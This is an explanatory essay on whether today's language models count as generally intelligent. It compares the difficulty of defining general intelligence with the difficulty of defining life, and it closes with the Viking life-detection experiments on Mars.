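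- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass as a person in a text conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
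- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They hold that the best language models of early 2026 had reached the first two. They don't think general intelligence requires the third, since very few people have ever reached it.

The tiers organise evidence sensibly, but they work better for people than for machines. Someone who wins a medal in a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also follow a recipe and notice when a friend is joking. A tester has to check each of these abilities separately in a language model.

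Starting from clear cases works well when a new case resembles one of them in nearly every respect. A language model resembles a person in its conversation and its range of subjects, but it learns differently and has no body. We can't work out from the clear cases alone which of these similarities and differences matter most.

### Their answers to objections

Chen and colleagues reply to a long list of objections. These are some of them, as Johnson and Daily Nous report them:

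| Objection to language models | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They state falsehoods with confidence | People have false memories and cognitive biases |
| They have no model of the world | It is enough to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They have no body | We would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio |
| They don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi could be intelligent although it only answers questions |
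| They need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |

The first answer rebuts critics who demand perfection. But one reader of Daily Nous objected that a philosophy professor can usually recognize the limits of her knowledge, whereas a model's errors are much harder to predict. A critic could therefore accept that everyone makes mistakes and still ask that a system be better at recognizing when it is likely to be wrong.

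The answer about chess masters assumes that intelligence is the level of skill a system reaches. Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system learns, so by his definition the player who needed only a year is more intelligent, other things being equal. The objection and the answer therefore use different concepts of intelligence, and neither side is mistaken about language models.

Another reader, Will Conner, thinks a general intelligence may have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. He objects that the article treats "intelligent" and "generally intelligent" as the same thing. An oracle that only answers questions may be intelligent, but that doesn't show that it is generally intelligent. His criticism of the example is fair, but an oracle that could answer questions on any subject would have great breadth, so whether it counts as generally intelligent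 depends on whether general intelligence also requires setting goals.

Chen and colleagues' answer about bodies has a similar problem. Daniel Story points out that they start from the cognitive tasks humans can do, then accuse critics of human-centred bias for including tasks that involve movement. If catching a ball is partly a cognitive task, their definition seems to include it. They can exclude it or say that "almost all" allows for the exception, but either way they are choosing which abilities count.

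*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, notes that Chen and colleagues shift from the term "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second term often implies human-level ability, so evidence of breadth may seem to support a stronger claim than it does.

### Does it matter how the model works?

Other critics object to judging people and machines by behaviour alone. Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat both as black boxes, systems that one can judge only by their outputs. Vannacci argues that we derived the concept of intelligence from human minds, whose workings we don't fully understand. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) through statistical optimisation. Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour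 without assuming intelligence. On this view, establishing that a machine was generally intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did.

Vannacci's requirement is too strong, although we did come to know about people and models in different ways. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of brain cells, people would still be intelligent. An explanation of how something works is generally compatible with a description of what it can do. Doctors can explain how the heart works, for example, without denying that it pumps blood. By Vannacci's standard, a machine could also become less intelligent just because its engineers understood it better.

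Knowing the operating principle, that a model predicts tokens, also doesn't explain how it solves a particular geometry problem or why it fails at the next one. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, as saying that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument in the comments on Daily Nous. He points out that a large enough look-up table could in principle pass any test that uses a keyboard, although no one would call it intelligent. In his view, we attribute intelligence to other people because we have reason to think they produce their answers in much the same way as we do. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

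Maudlin is right that background knowledge affects what we can infer from behaviour. But the look-up table matters only if one's concept of intelligence includes how a system produces its answers. Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. A language model is far too small to store an answer to every possible conversation, so it must be doing something other than looking up complete answers.

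### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A few days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia made the more than 100,000 chips used to train it.

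In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Being vague about the date is acceptable by itself, since a vague term has no exact starting point. But Brockman and Huang didn't specify what a system must have enough of to count as AGI.

Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus as saying that declaring victory without a definition, as he thinks Huang did, "simply muddies the waters". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra manages one or two. An advantage of their rule is that they announced it in advance. But the choice of tasks,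 and of eight as the threshold, is a convention, and people could still reasonably disagree about a system that managed seven.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the release, confirms that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, adds that no test is generally accepted, so it compared Astra with many that researchers have proposed. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it scored much lower on several tests of computer work, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On a test of unfamiliar games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives top scores of 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. Researchers hadn't yet tried Astra on some of the other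 proposed tests.

The society also points out that it matters which system a claim refers to. Around the same time, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to a famous problem in mathematics. An unreleased model had produced the solution, and Astra had only helped to check it. Several systems may together cover a broad range of tasks without any one of them being general.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reply that odd failures don't disprove general intelligence. These views are compatible, because Walsh was doubting that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. A single failure would refute that claim, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that Astra can do a broad range of things.

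### Did generality come first?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he treats generality as separate from level of ability, so the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a calculator is superhuman but narrow. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that these models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

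Agüera y Arcas suggests that a system that masters language acquires a much broader capacity along with it. Developers train a language model on a single task, predicting the next word, but doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Working out who committed the crime, for example, helps a model predict the last word of a detective story. Musser notes that language can be separated from other abilities in people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separate in the models.

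Separating breadth from level helps explain why people give such different dates for the arrival of AGI. But the two aren't completely independent. Agüera y Arcas says that the set of things one can ask a model to do is open-ended, but a system can accept any request and still fail at most tasks. To count as broad, it has to succeed at many kinds of task, so someone has to decide how good an answer must be to count as a success. The doubt about the early models is largely about degree, because they were quite general if a rough attempt is enough, but much narrower if the answer has to be good enough to use without checking.

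Other AI researchers look for different abilities. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people while having read far less. Higher scores on today's tests wouldn't answer this objection, which concerns how efficiently a system learns. Goertzel found that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing what Goertzel can do is already a lot for a machine, so his complaint is more evidence that Astra lacks human-level creativity than that it lacks breadth.

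### Are people general?

In most of these arguments, humans serve as the clearest example of general intelligence, but the AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that humans are general at all. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, saying people are terrible at it because they can't remember and search enough possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and a reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

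Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he described the human brain and the large models behind current AI as approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can carry out any computation). He argued that such systems could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had missed how impressive it is that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess.

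Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, is bad at chess by any objective standard, since writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. In their view, we think he is good only because we compare him with other people. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were, because people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think we feel general because we can't see the problems we can't handle.

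People can't learn most possible rules, but that is a poor reason to call them narrow. Suppose a lamp is controlled by a panel of 30 switches, and a rule determines whether the lamp is on for each setting of the switches. There are more than a billion settings, and for most of the possible rules, no description is much shorter than the full list of answers. These rules have no useful pattern, so neither a person nor a machine with the same amount of memory could learn them.

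Hassabis's argument also has a weakness, because it relies on unlimited resources. Given enough time, memory and data, a program that just stored every example it saw would learn any task with a finite number of possible questions. Few would call it generally intelligent. People differ from such a program in how much they can learn from limited experience, and the two sides disagree less about this than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can quickly learn a wide range of "incredible things", though they refuse to call this generality.

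Part of the dispute is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues think calling a system general is inconsistent if it covers only some tasks. In ordinary usage, however, the word means broad compared with the alternatives, as in a general store, which doesn't stock everything. People are broad compared with chess engines and probably with every other animal. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word matters when it names a field's goal, because researchers who equate generality with humans may aim only to imitate people. That is a reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't show that people aren't general in the ordinary sense.

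They propose building a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This is a very broad requirement despite their case for specialisation, and they don't specify what makes a task useful, so someone still has to choose the tasks.

Hassabis's position shows why it helps to distinguish breadth from level. In January 2026, a month after comparing AI models to the brain as general learners, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The two views are consistent because a system may be able to learn many kinds of things and still do most of them worse than a person.

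If LeCun were right that nothing is generally intelligent, people and language models would both clearly lack general intelligence, so language models wouldn't be borderline cases. Chen and colleagues assume that people have it, but Johnson quotes Chen stating their conclusion without that assumption: insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this version too. They cite a test by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Most adults could do it, and Goldfeder and colleagues think success with language alone doesn't make up for failing. Even if everyone stopped using the word "general", the two groups would still disagree about whether a machine that can pass a physics exam also has to be able to do physical tasks in unfamiliar places.

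## How far does the comparison between general intelligence and life hold?

Biologists have learned a great deal about living things without agreeing on a definition of life or on whether viruses are alive. Perhaps psychologists and AI researchers can do just as well without an agreed definition of general intelligence. This analogy works only if whatever makes "life" a useful word is also true of "general intelligence".

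The philosopher Colin Allen makes this kind of argument about cognition, a broad term for mental processes such as memory and reasoning. In *On (not) defining cognition* (2017), he argues that cognitive scientists should be no more embarrassed about lacking a definition of cognition than biologists are about lacking one of life. Biologists will go on studying viruses with the techniques they use on cells, and won't start using those techniques on rocks, whether or not anyone decides that viruses are alive.

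Allen's main reason is that researchers seldom study cognition as such; they study memory, learning or decision-making. In 1972, for example, Macnab and Koshland studied how bacteria swim towards chemicals that attract them. They suddenly raised the concentration of one such chemical throughout the liquid holding the bacteria. The bacteria stopped tumbling and swam steadily, but in different directions. The concentration was the same everywhere, so the bacteria must have compared it with what it had been a moment earlier. Biologists can investigate this simple kind of memory without deciding whether bacteria have cognition.

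A rough description is enough to start studying something, as when people investigated gold by collecting samples of soft, yellow metal. Allen thinks "adaptive information processing" can serve as a rough description of cognition. New students can use it to decide what to look at, although it leaves open whether a system has to adapt within seconds, within a lifetime or over many generations. "Success across a broad range of problems" could serve as a rough description of general intelligence.

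Allen's argument applies only partly to general intelligence. A psychologist can study memory without defining general intelligence, just as a biologist can study viral genes without defining life. But someone who claims that a machine is generally intelligent is saying that it has enough of the right abilities, and studying each ability separately doesn't establish which ones are needed or how many.

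The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) asked what hope there is of defining intelligence if researchers can't agree on what life is. He answered that formal definitions already exist, based on optimal problem solvers such as AIXI. The doubt remains, because people can disagree about whether to accept even an exact definition. Legg and Hutter's formula, for instance, leaves open the choice of reference machine.

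### Does a vague word stop working at close range?

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, lists life, love, justice and freedom as concepts that are fuzzy but useful. In a 2026 essay, she argues that AGI used to be such a concept but no longer is.

She compares AGI to a cloud of related ideas. When researchers introduced the term, each AI program did one thing, such as filtering spam or recognising postcodes. All the ideas in the cloud were far away, so "AGI" pointed in a clear enough direction. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so one listener may now take "AGI" to mean a chatbot that can use tools, and another a system that could run civilisation without people.

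AI is very good at some things and poor at others, so Toner expects long gaps between when it meets one definition of AGI and when it meets the next. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met most definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them might have mattered less. People have already claimed that AGI arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others think it is at least a decade away.

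Toner is probably right about AGI, but being close to a vague concept can't be the whole problem, because biologists work with living things every day and still find "alive" a useful word. A vague word's usefulness seems to depend on how many of the things people want to discuss are borderline cases. A vet or a farmer deals almost entirely with things that are clearly alive or clearly not. Discussions of AGI mostly concern a few systems that meet some definitions and not others. A chemist trying to build a cell from scratch has a similar problem, because nearly everything she makes will be a borderline case. She would do better to say that her droplets grow and divide but don't evolve than to argue about whether they are alive.

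Toner similarly suggests naming a specific milestone, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. People could still disagree about whether a system had reached one of these, but they would be discussing the same thing.

Her criticism applies less to general intelligence in the sense of breadth. She says that the original ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was below human level in most ways but clearly "general" in a way that earlier systems weren't. So she still finds it meaningful to call one system more general than another, but she wants to give up the idea of a single point at which AGI arrives.

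### Where the two concepts are alike

Living things usually metabolise, grow, reproduce and evolve. Similarly, people who can argue a point can usually also cook a meal and learn a new card game. In both cases, it is hard to classify things that have only some of the usual properties. A virus evolves but has no metabolism of its own, and a language model can explain a recipe but can't cook it without a body.

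The order of the middle cases also depends on how much weight each property gets. A flame ranks above a virus if metabolism counts most, and below it if evolution does. Similarly, an office manager and a plumber could rank a person and a language model in opposite orders because they weigh abilities differently. The weights hardly affect the clear cases. A bacterium ranks above a flame under any weighting of the properties of life, and a person is more general than a calculator under almost any sensible weighting.

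General intelligence and life are also alike in having few independent examples. Biologists have only one origin of life to generalise from. People are the only example of human-level general intelligence that most researchers accept, and language models aren't an independent second example, because they learned from human writing.

Researchers on intelligence are somewhat better off than biologists studying life, because evolution seems to have produced some ingredients of intelligence more than once. Biologists have no such evidence about life as a whole. Allen describes evidence that octopuses have memory networks resembling those in the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain. Honeybees have similar structures. Octopuses, honeybees and mammals are very distantly related, which suggests that these networks evolved separately and that a large memory for associations may require something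 like them. Still, octopuses and honeybees can only help explain particular abilities, because neither has nearly as broad a range of abilities as a person.

### "More intelligent" and "more alive"

People often say that a dog is more intelligent than a hen, but hardly anyone says it is more alive, except as a figure of speech. It therefore matters very little if biologists can't say whether a virus is more alive than a flame. People often do want a ranking of general intelligence, for example when they ask whether machines have overtaken people, and the answer may depend on the weights.

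This is a weakness in the comparison with life, but other useful concepts, such as health, also come in degrees and depend on how their components are weighted. A doctor can say that a patient with asthma is healthier now than he was last week, when he also had pneumonia. Whether someone with asthma is healthier than someone with a bad knee is harder to say, and a singer and a footballer might give different answers. The word "healthy" is still useful because people can apply it where the answer is clear and describe the specific conditions where it isn't.

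Health is therefore a better model than life for comparing systems, but life is better for deciding whether a system has general intelligence at all, because that question is mostly about which properties a thing must have.

### What keeps the abilities together?

In a cell, metabolism, DNA and the membrane support one another, and all known cells share ancestors and much of their chemistry. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar cell with ribosomes can therefore be fairly sure that it also has DNA and a membrane. The word "alive" is useful partly because it allows such inferences.

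We can similarly infer one human ability from another. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, point out that someone who speaks to you in complex sentences can very likely also plan dinner. They think this is simply because humans are good at both. We can't assume the same of other species. A child who is skilled with tools can usually count and recognise themselves in a mirror, but a sea otter's use of tools doesn't show that it can do either.

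The same caution applies to machines. Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly among AI models, so something connects the abilities that those benchmarks test. Allen suggests how such a connection could be real but shallow. Radios, electronic fuel injection and adjustable wing mirrors regularly occur together in cars. This is no accident, since they even share an electrical system, but a radio doesn't help the engine run. Similarly, language models may be good at both translation and programming mainly because customers want both.

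Researchers can test whether abilities depend on each other by removing one and checking whether the others get worse. A car's engine runs just as well without the radio, whereas a cell that loses its metabolism soon stops copying its DNA unless something else supplies what it needs. For AI, a developer could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes computer code, and see whether the one trained without code is also worse at solving puzzles in ordinary language. If many abilities depended on each other in this way, "general intelligence" would be a useful term for much the same reason as "life". Otherwise, it would be more like "fully equipped", which means that a car has many features but doesn't imply that they are related.

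### Are there any undisputed cases?

Everyone agrees that dogs and oak trees are alive, and biologists reject definitions that imply otherwise. General intelligence has no example that everyone accepts, since LeCun denies that even people have it. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik also says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and make many new connections, but their fast-changing minds make them poor at long-term planning.

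Such conflicts are a good reason to doubt that one system could be the best at everything, but they don't rule out a broad system. A Swiss army knife cuts wood less well than a saw and turns screws less well than a screwdriver, but it is a more general tool than either.

The lack of an undisputed case makes definitions of general intelligence harder to test. Almost everyone thinks a definition of life is worse if it excludes mules, but Gopnik and LeCun may think a definition of general intelligence is better if it excludes people. Nearly everyone does accept some comparisons, though. LeCun and his co-authors say that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, and nobody says this of a calculator. A definition that ranked the calculator above a person for breadth would therefore fail by almost anyone's standard, as would a definition of life that excluded dogs.

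### Definitions that people can aim at

A bacterium has the same metabolism whether or not biologists regard metabolism as essential to life, but AI developers respond to definitions of AGI. If an influential definition requires an AGI to pass certain tests, companies have a reason to train their systems for those tests, and passing them then becomes weaker evidence of any other ability.

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, points out that if intelligence is just the ability to pass intelligence tests, someone could design a test to defeat any given agent. He infers that there can't be a fixed test of general intelligence. This goes too far, because his argument shows only that no agent can pass every possible test. A fixed test that some clever agents fail might still be a good guide to how intelligent most systems are, provided nobody has trained them for it.

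The contrast between microbes and AI is one between things that people find and things that people build. Microbes don't respond to definitions of life, nor crows to definitions of intelligence, but people who try to create life do respond to definitions of it. Machery quotes the computer scientist Christopher Langton, who hoped to build models so lifelike that they would stop being models and become examples of life. Researchers in this field often think they need a definition to know what to aim for. If there were a large prize for the first laboratory to make something that met NASA's definition of life, a team might well win it with a mixture of molecules that satisfied the wording but was of no other interest. Artificial life therefore has the same problem as AI, though much less money depends on it.

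This also helps to explain why people often change their idea of intelligence after a machine meets it. Desmond and Haslam cite the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Changing the standard can be reasonable when a machine's success shows that the old one was poor, though it would be unfair to keep raising it just to prevent machines from meeting it. Chess programs, for example, showed that a machine can play superbly without the other abilities that usually go with skill at chess in people. Similarly, someone who treated growth as a sure sign of life would have to reconsider after watching a salt crystal grow.

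### Could a theory settle the matter?

Machery argued that defining the everyday concept of life is impossible, and that defining a scientific one is pointless. His argument about the everyday concept seems to apply at least as well to intelligence. Critics of definitions of intelligence, like critics of definitions of life, often appeal to everyday judgements. Chen's objection about children and adults, for example, matters only if a definition of intelligence has to fit what people ordinarily say. But people's judgements conflict. Many would say that playing superb chess takes intelligence, that a chess program plays superb chess, and that the program isn't intelligent. A definition has to reject at least one of these judgements, and people could reasonably disagree about which.

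Scientists in different fields want to know different things. A psychologist may want to explain why some people do better than others at school, and the g factor is useful for that. An engineer may want to predict how a machine will cope with an unfamiliar job, and a g factor calculated from people's scores won't help her do that. *Demarcating cognition* (Keijzer, 2020) proposes a scientific concept of cognition that is tied to a material domain and doesn't depend on intuitions about which things have minds. Such a concept could give researchers a more stable subject, as the narrower concept of fish did for zoologists. It would be less useful for deciding whether a machine is intelligent in the ordinary sense.

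People define general intelligence, like life, for various purposes, which is a reason to expect several definitions rather than to give up on defining it. A theory may one day connect these definitions. Machery distinguishes a definition that only sorts things correctly from one that also explains their properties. "H₂O" is an explanatory definition of water because the structure of water molecules explains why water boils at 100 degrees.

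A theory that did the same for general intelligence would have to explain why people who are good at vocabulary tests also tend to be good at puzzles, and why a machine can solve very hard mathematics problems but fail at routine computer work. Most importantly, it would have to predict how far a system's success will carry over to new kinds of problems, since that is what people most want to know when they ask whether a system is general. It should also give the same explanation for people, octopuses and machines, as molecular theory does for ice, water and steam. If each needed a different explanation, "general intelligence" would be one name for several different things, as "jade" is for two minerals.

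Schmidhuber thinks AI already has a sound general theory in AIXI. That theory describes what an agent with unlimited computing power should do once someone has chosen the weights, but it doesn't explain why brains and neural networks, which have very limited resources, can solve new problems at all.

Another candidate starts from prediction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, told Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that the models' success supports an old neuroscience hypothesis that brains evolved to predict the future. He argues that predicting well forces a system to understand. For example, a student can memorise the product of every pair of one-digit numbers. But there are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, so it is much easier to learn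 a method, which also works for pairs the student has never seen.

This plausibly explains how practice on some problems can lead to success on others, but it doesn't yet show how far that success will extend. For example, learning to multiply three-digit numbers helps with four-digit numbers but not with cooking. Agüera y Arcas himself says the question is how well a model generalises outside its original domain.

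Even a complete theory of general intelligence might leave some comparisons between systems unsettled. Physicists found that "hot" and "cold" correspond to a single quantity, temperature, so they can rank any two objects by it. General intelligence might depend on several mechanisms that vary independently, such as one for memory and another for planning. Someone could then know everything about how two systems work and still have to decide how much each mechanism counts before saying which system is more intelligent.

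### Does intelligence require life?

Agüera y Arcas connects life and intelligence more closely than anyone else discussed so far. He told Crockett that he defines life as matter that computes and can modify itself, grow, heal and make copies that inherit its features. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s that a machine would need three things to build a copy of itself, namely a set of instructions, a device that could follow them to build things, and a way to copy the instructions. The instructions would also have to describe the device. Biologists later found that DNA and ribosomes play these roles in cells. According to Agüera y Arcas, von Neumann also realised that the building device is a general-purpose computer, one that works on atoms and molecules instead of abstract symbols.

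This definition concerns what a thing does, not what it is made of. If you break a rock in half, you get two rocks, but half a kidney no longer does a kidney's job. Different materials can do the same job, as the wings of birds and insects show. Agüera y Arcas also defines intelligence by what it does, as the ability to model the world, oneself and others, and to use the predictions to continue existing. He concludes that "the moment you have a living system, it has to be intelligent".

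Agüera y Arcas's account explains why one might expect both life and intelligence to occur in very different materials. But two things can both involve computation and have little else in common. A pocket calculator computes, but it is neither alive nor generally intelligent. A familiar objection to his definition of life is that a mule is alive but can't replicate itself. And if every bacterium is intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes a bacterium from a person. He could say that the person has far more intelligence, but then he needs a way to measure it, and he doubts that intelligence is a single quantity.

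Others think that only living things can be intelligent, so a computer can't be, whatever it does. Agüera y Arcas replies that technology is part of life. A cochlear implant, a device that restores some hearing, can't grow or reproduce by itself, but neither can a kidney. Both depend on a larger system that makes more of them. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about cars, which multiply and change over the years with the help of mines and factories, much as animals reproduce with the help of their surroundings.

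This reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree. A biologist can say that a kidney consists of living cells and an implant doesn't, and then restate the claim as one about organisms. A more useful question is what being an organism is supposed to add to intelligence.

Bruiger argues that what happens matters to an organism because it depends on its surroundings and can die. A machine has nothing at stake, and in his view any intelligence it shows belongs to the people who made it. He concludes that a reasonable definition of intelligence has to be based on biology, where intelligence is the ability to survive. A machine could have intelligence of its own only if it maintained itself as an organism does, and people might then find it hard to control.

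Defining intelligence as the ability to survive gives strange results. It makes all living things intelligent, which Bruiger accepts. Grasses would count as highly intelligent, even though, as Desmond and Haslam remark, they have spread over much of the Earth without planning anything. The claim that a machine's skill belongs to its makers is also doubtful. IBM's chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which its programmers couldn't have done themselves, so the skill wasn't simply theirs. A defender of Bruiger could reply that the programmers wrote the method that found the moves. That is a good answer for a chess program but a weaker one for a system that learns methods its developers don't know.

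Bruiger's point about what matters to an organism is more interesting, but it seems to be separate from breadth. Suppose a machine could repair engines, diagnose illnesses and learn new games as well as any person, but nothing that happened mattered to it. That might be a reason to deny that it had a life of its own or interests that others should respect, but it would still succeed across a broad range of problems. Depending on its surroundings might help a system become general, because a creature that has to feed itself in changing conditions must cope with whatever happens. Bruiger suggests that evolution favours general abilities in unstable conditions and fixed habits in stable ones. That claim concerns how general intelligence arises in nature and leaves open whether engineers can produce it another way.

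### Is intelligence in the eye of the beholder?

Desmond and Haslam think intelligence is a label people attach to a mix of traits that helped their ancestors survive, such as planning, communicating and making tools. Noticing these traits in others was useful, because a clever neighbour was worth copying or befriending. They therefore compare intelligence to beauty, which also depends on the observer.

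On one view, we see something as intelligent when it solves a problem in a way that surprises us. *Portia* spiders can plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight, which impresses people who expect little of spiders. We tend to stop calling such behaviour intelligent once we get used to it or learn how it works.

People don't seem to mean surprise when they call something intelligent, though surprise may well explain when they notice intelligence. A teacher whose best pupil wins the mathematics prize every year stops being surprised but doesn't think the pupil has become less intelligent. People are also surprised when a clever friend does something foolish. Desmond and Haslam themselves say that the discovery about the spiders didn't change what the spiders had been doing.

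They also compare intelligence to a rainbow, which people can see only with the sun behind them and which they divide into colours partly by convention. This comparison suits their argument better than the one with beauty, but it supports a milder conclusion, that a fact can depend on where someone stands without being a matter of opinion. Two people standing apart see a rainbow in different places, yet each can photograph it, and a physicist can calculate where each will see it.

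Which problems count towards general intelligence depends on what someone wants to know, and people tend to choose problems that humans are good at. But once someone has chosen and weighted the problems, how well a spider or a machine performs on them does not depend on the observer. Desmond and Haslam describe life, too, as a helpful shorthand for a complex idea. Biologists who disagree about whether metabolism matters more than evolution will classify viruses differently, but they can all check whether a particular virus has genes for a ribosome.

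## How do scientists test for life without an agreed definition?

Engineers have to decide which instruments a spacecraft will use to look for life beyond Earth, even though biologists haven't agreed on what life is. NASA had this problem when it built the two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. The scientists behind one experiment decided in advance which result would count as a sign of life. The experiment produced that result, but most of the mission's scientists concluded that it hadn't found life.

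### The Viking tests

Each Viking lander carried three experiments for detecting living microbes. The labelled-release test, which caused most of the argument, looked for metabolism. According to the *Archive of Viking Lander 1 and 2 Labeled Release Biology Experiment Data* in NASA's Planetary Data System, the lander sealed half a cubic centimetre of soil in a small chamber and added a few drops of water containing simple organic (carbon-based) compounds, such as glycine and lactate. These compounds contained radioactive carbon, so if microbes consumed them and gave off carbon dioxide, the gas would be radioactive and a detector would register it.

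The designers assumed that Martian life was based on carbon, could use at least one of the nutrients and would give off a carbon-based gas. So they needed a guess about the chemistry of life, but not a definition of it. They tried the nutrients on hundreds of types of organisms from Earth and chose compounds that seemed unlikely to react with lifeless soil.

Some chemical in the soil might still break down the nutrients, so the plan included a control. The lander would heat a second portion of soil to kill any microbes before adding the nutrients. If fresh soil gave off gas and heated soil gave off much less, that would count as a sign of life.

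*Possible Evidence for Panspermia*, an account of the experiment on the website of its leader, Gilbert Levin, reports that in the first run gas appeared immediately and rose quickly for three Martian days before levelling off. Soil from the same batch gave off almost none after being heated at 160 °C for three hours. The second lander, at a different site, also got a positive result. When it heated its controls to only about 50 °C, to distinguish more precisely between microbes and chemicals, the response weakened but didn't disappear. *The Viking Labeled Release experiment and life on Mars* (1997) states that the results met the established criteria for detecting microbes.

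Another instrument on each lander heated soil to as much as 500 °C and identified the vapours. It could detect organic compounds at a few parts per billion, but it found only two in the soil, both simple chlorine compounds that the team attributed to contamination from Earth. *What Is Life—and How Do We Search for It in Other Worlds?* calls this lack of organic matter the main argument against a biological interpretation. Gerald Soffen, Viking's project scientist, reportedly concluded that the absence of organics meant there was no life.

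The lack of organic matter was surprising even if Mars was lifeless, because meteorites should have delivered some. Scientists proposed that a reactive chemical in the soil was destroying it. This chemical could also have released gas from the nutrients, and heating the soil could have destroyed the chemical just as it would have killed microbes. *The Viking Biological Investigation* (1976), the mission's first report on the biology experiments, said that both chemical and biological interpretations were possible. Most scientists later settled on a chemical one.

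### How perchlorate reopened the argument

In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a compound of chlorine and oxygen, in Martian soil. Perchlorate can lie next to organic matter for billions of years without breaking it down, but destroys it quickly when heated, and Viking had heated the soil to search for organic matter. Rafael Navarro-González and colleagues added a little perchlorate to Chilean desert soil that contained organic matter, then analysed it as Viking had done. They got the same two chlorine compounds that Viking had found, as JPL's *Missing Piece Inspires New Look at Mars Puzzle* (2010) reports. *Viking landers did detect organics on Mars* (2011) gives their estimate that the Martian soil contained 0.7 to 6.5 parts per million of organic carbon, depending on the site.

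This removed the main argument against life, but it wasn't evidence for life, since the organic matter could have come from meteorites. But perchlorate also provided a better chemical explanation of the labelled-release result. McKay, Quinn and Stoker (2025) argue in *The Viking Biology Experiments on Mars revisited* that cosmic rays turn some of the perchlorate into hypochlorite, the type of compound found in household bleach. In the laboratory, hypochlorite releases carbon dioxide from organic compounds at about the rate that Viking measured.

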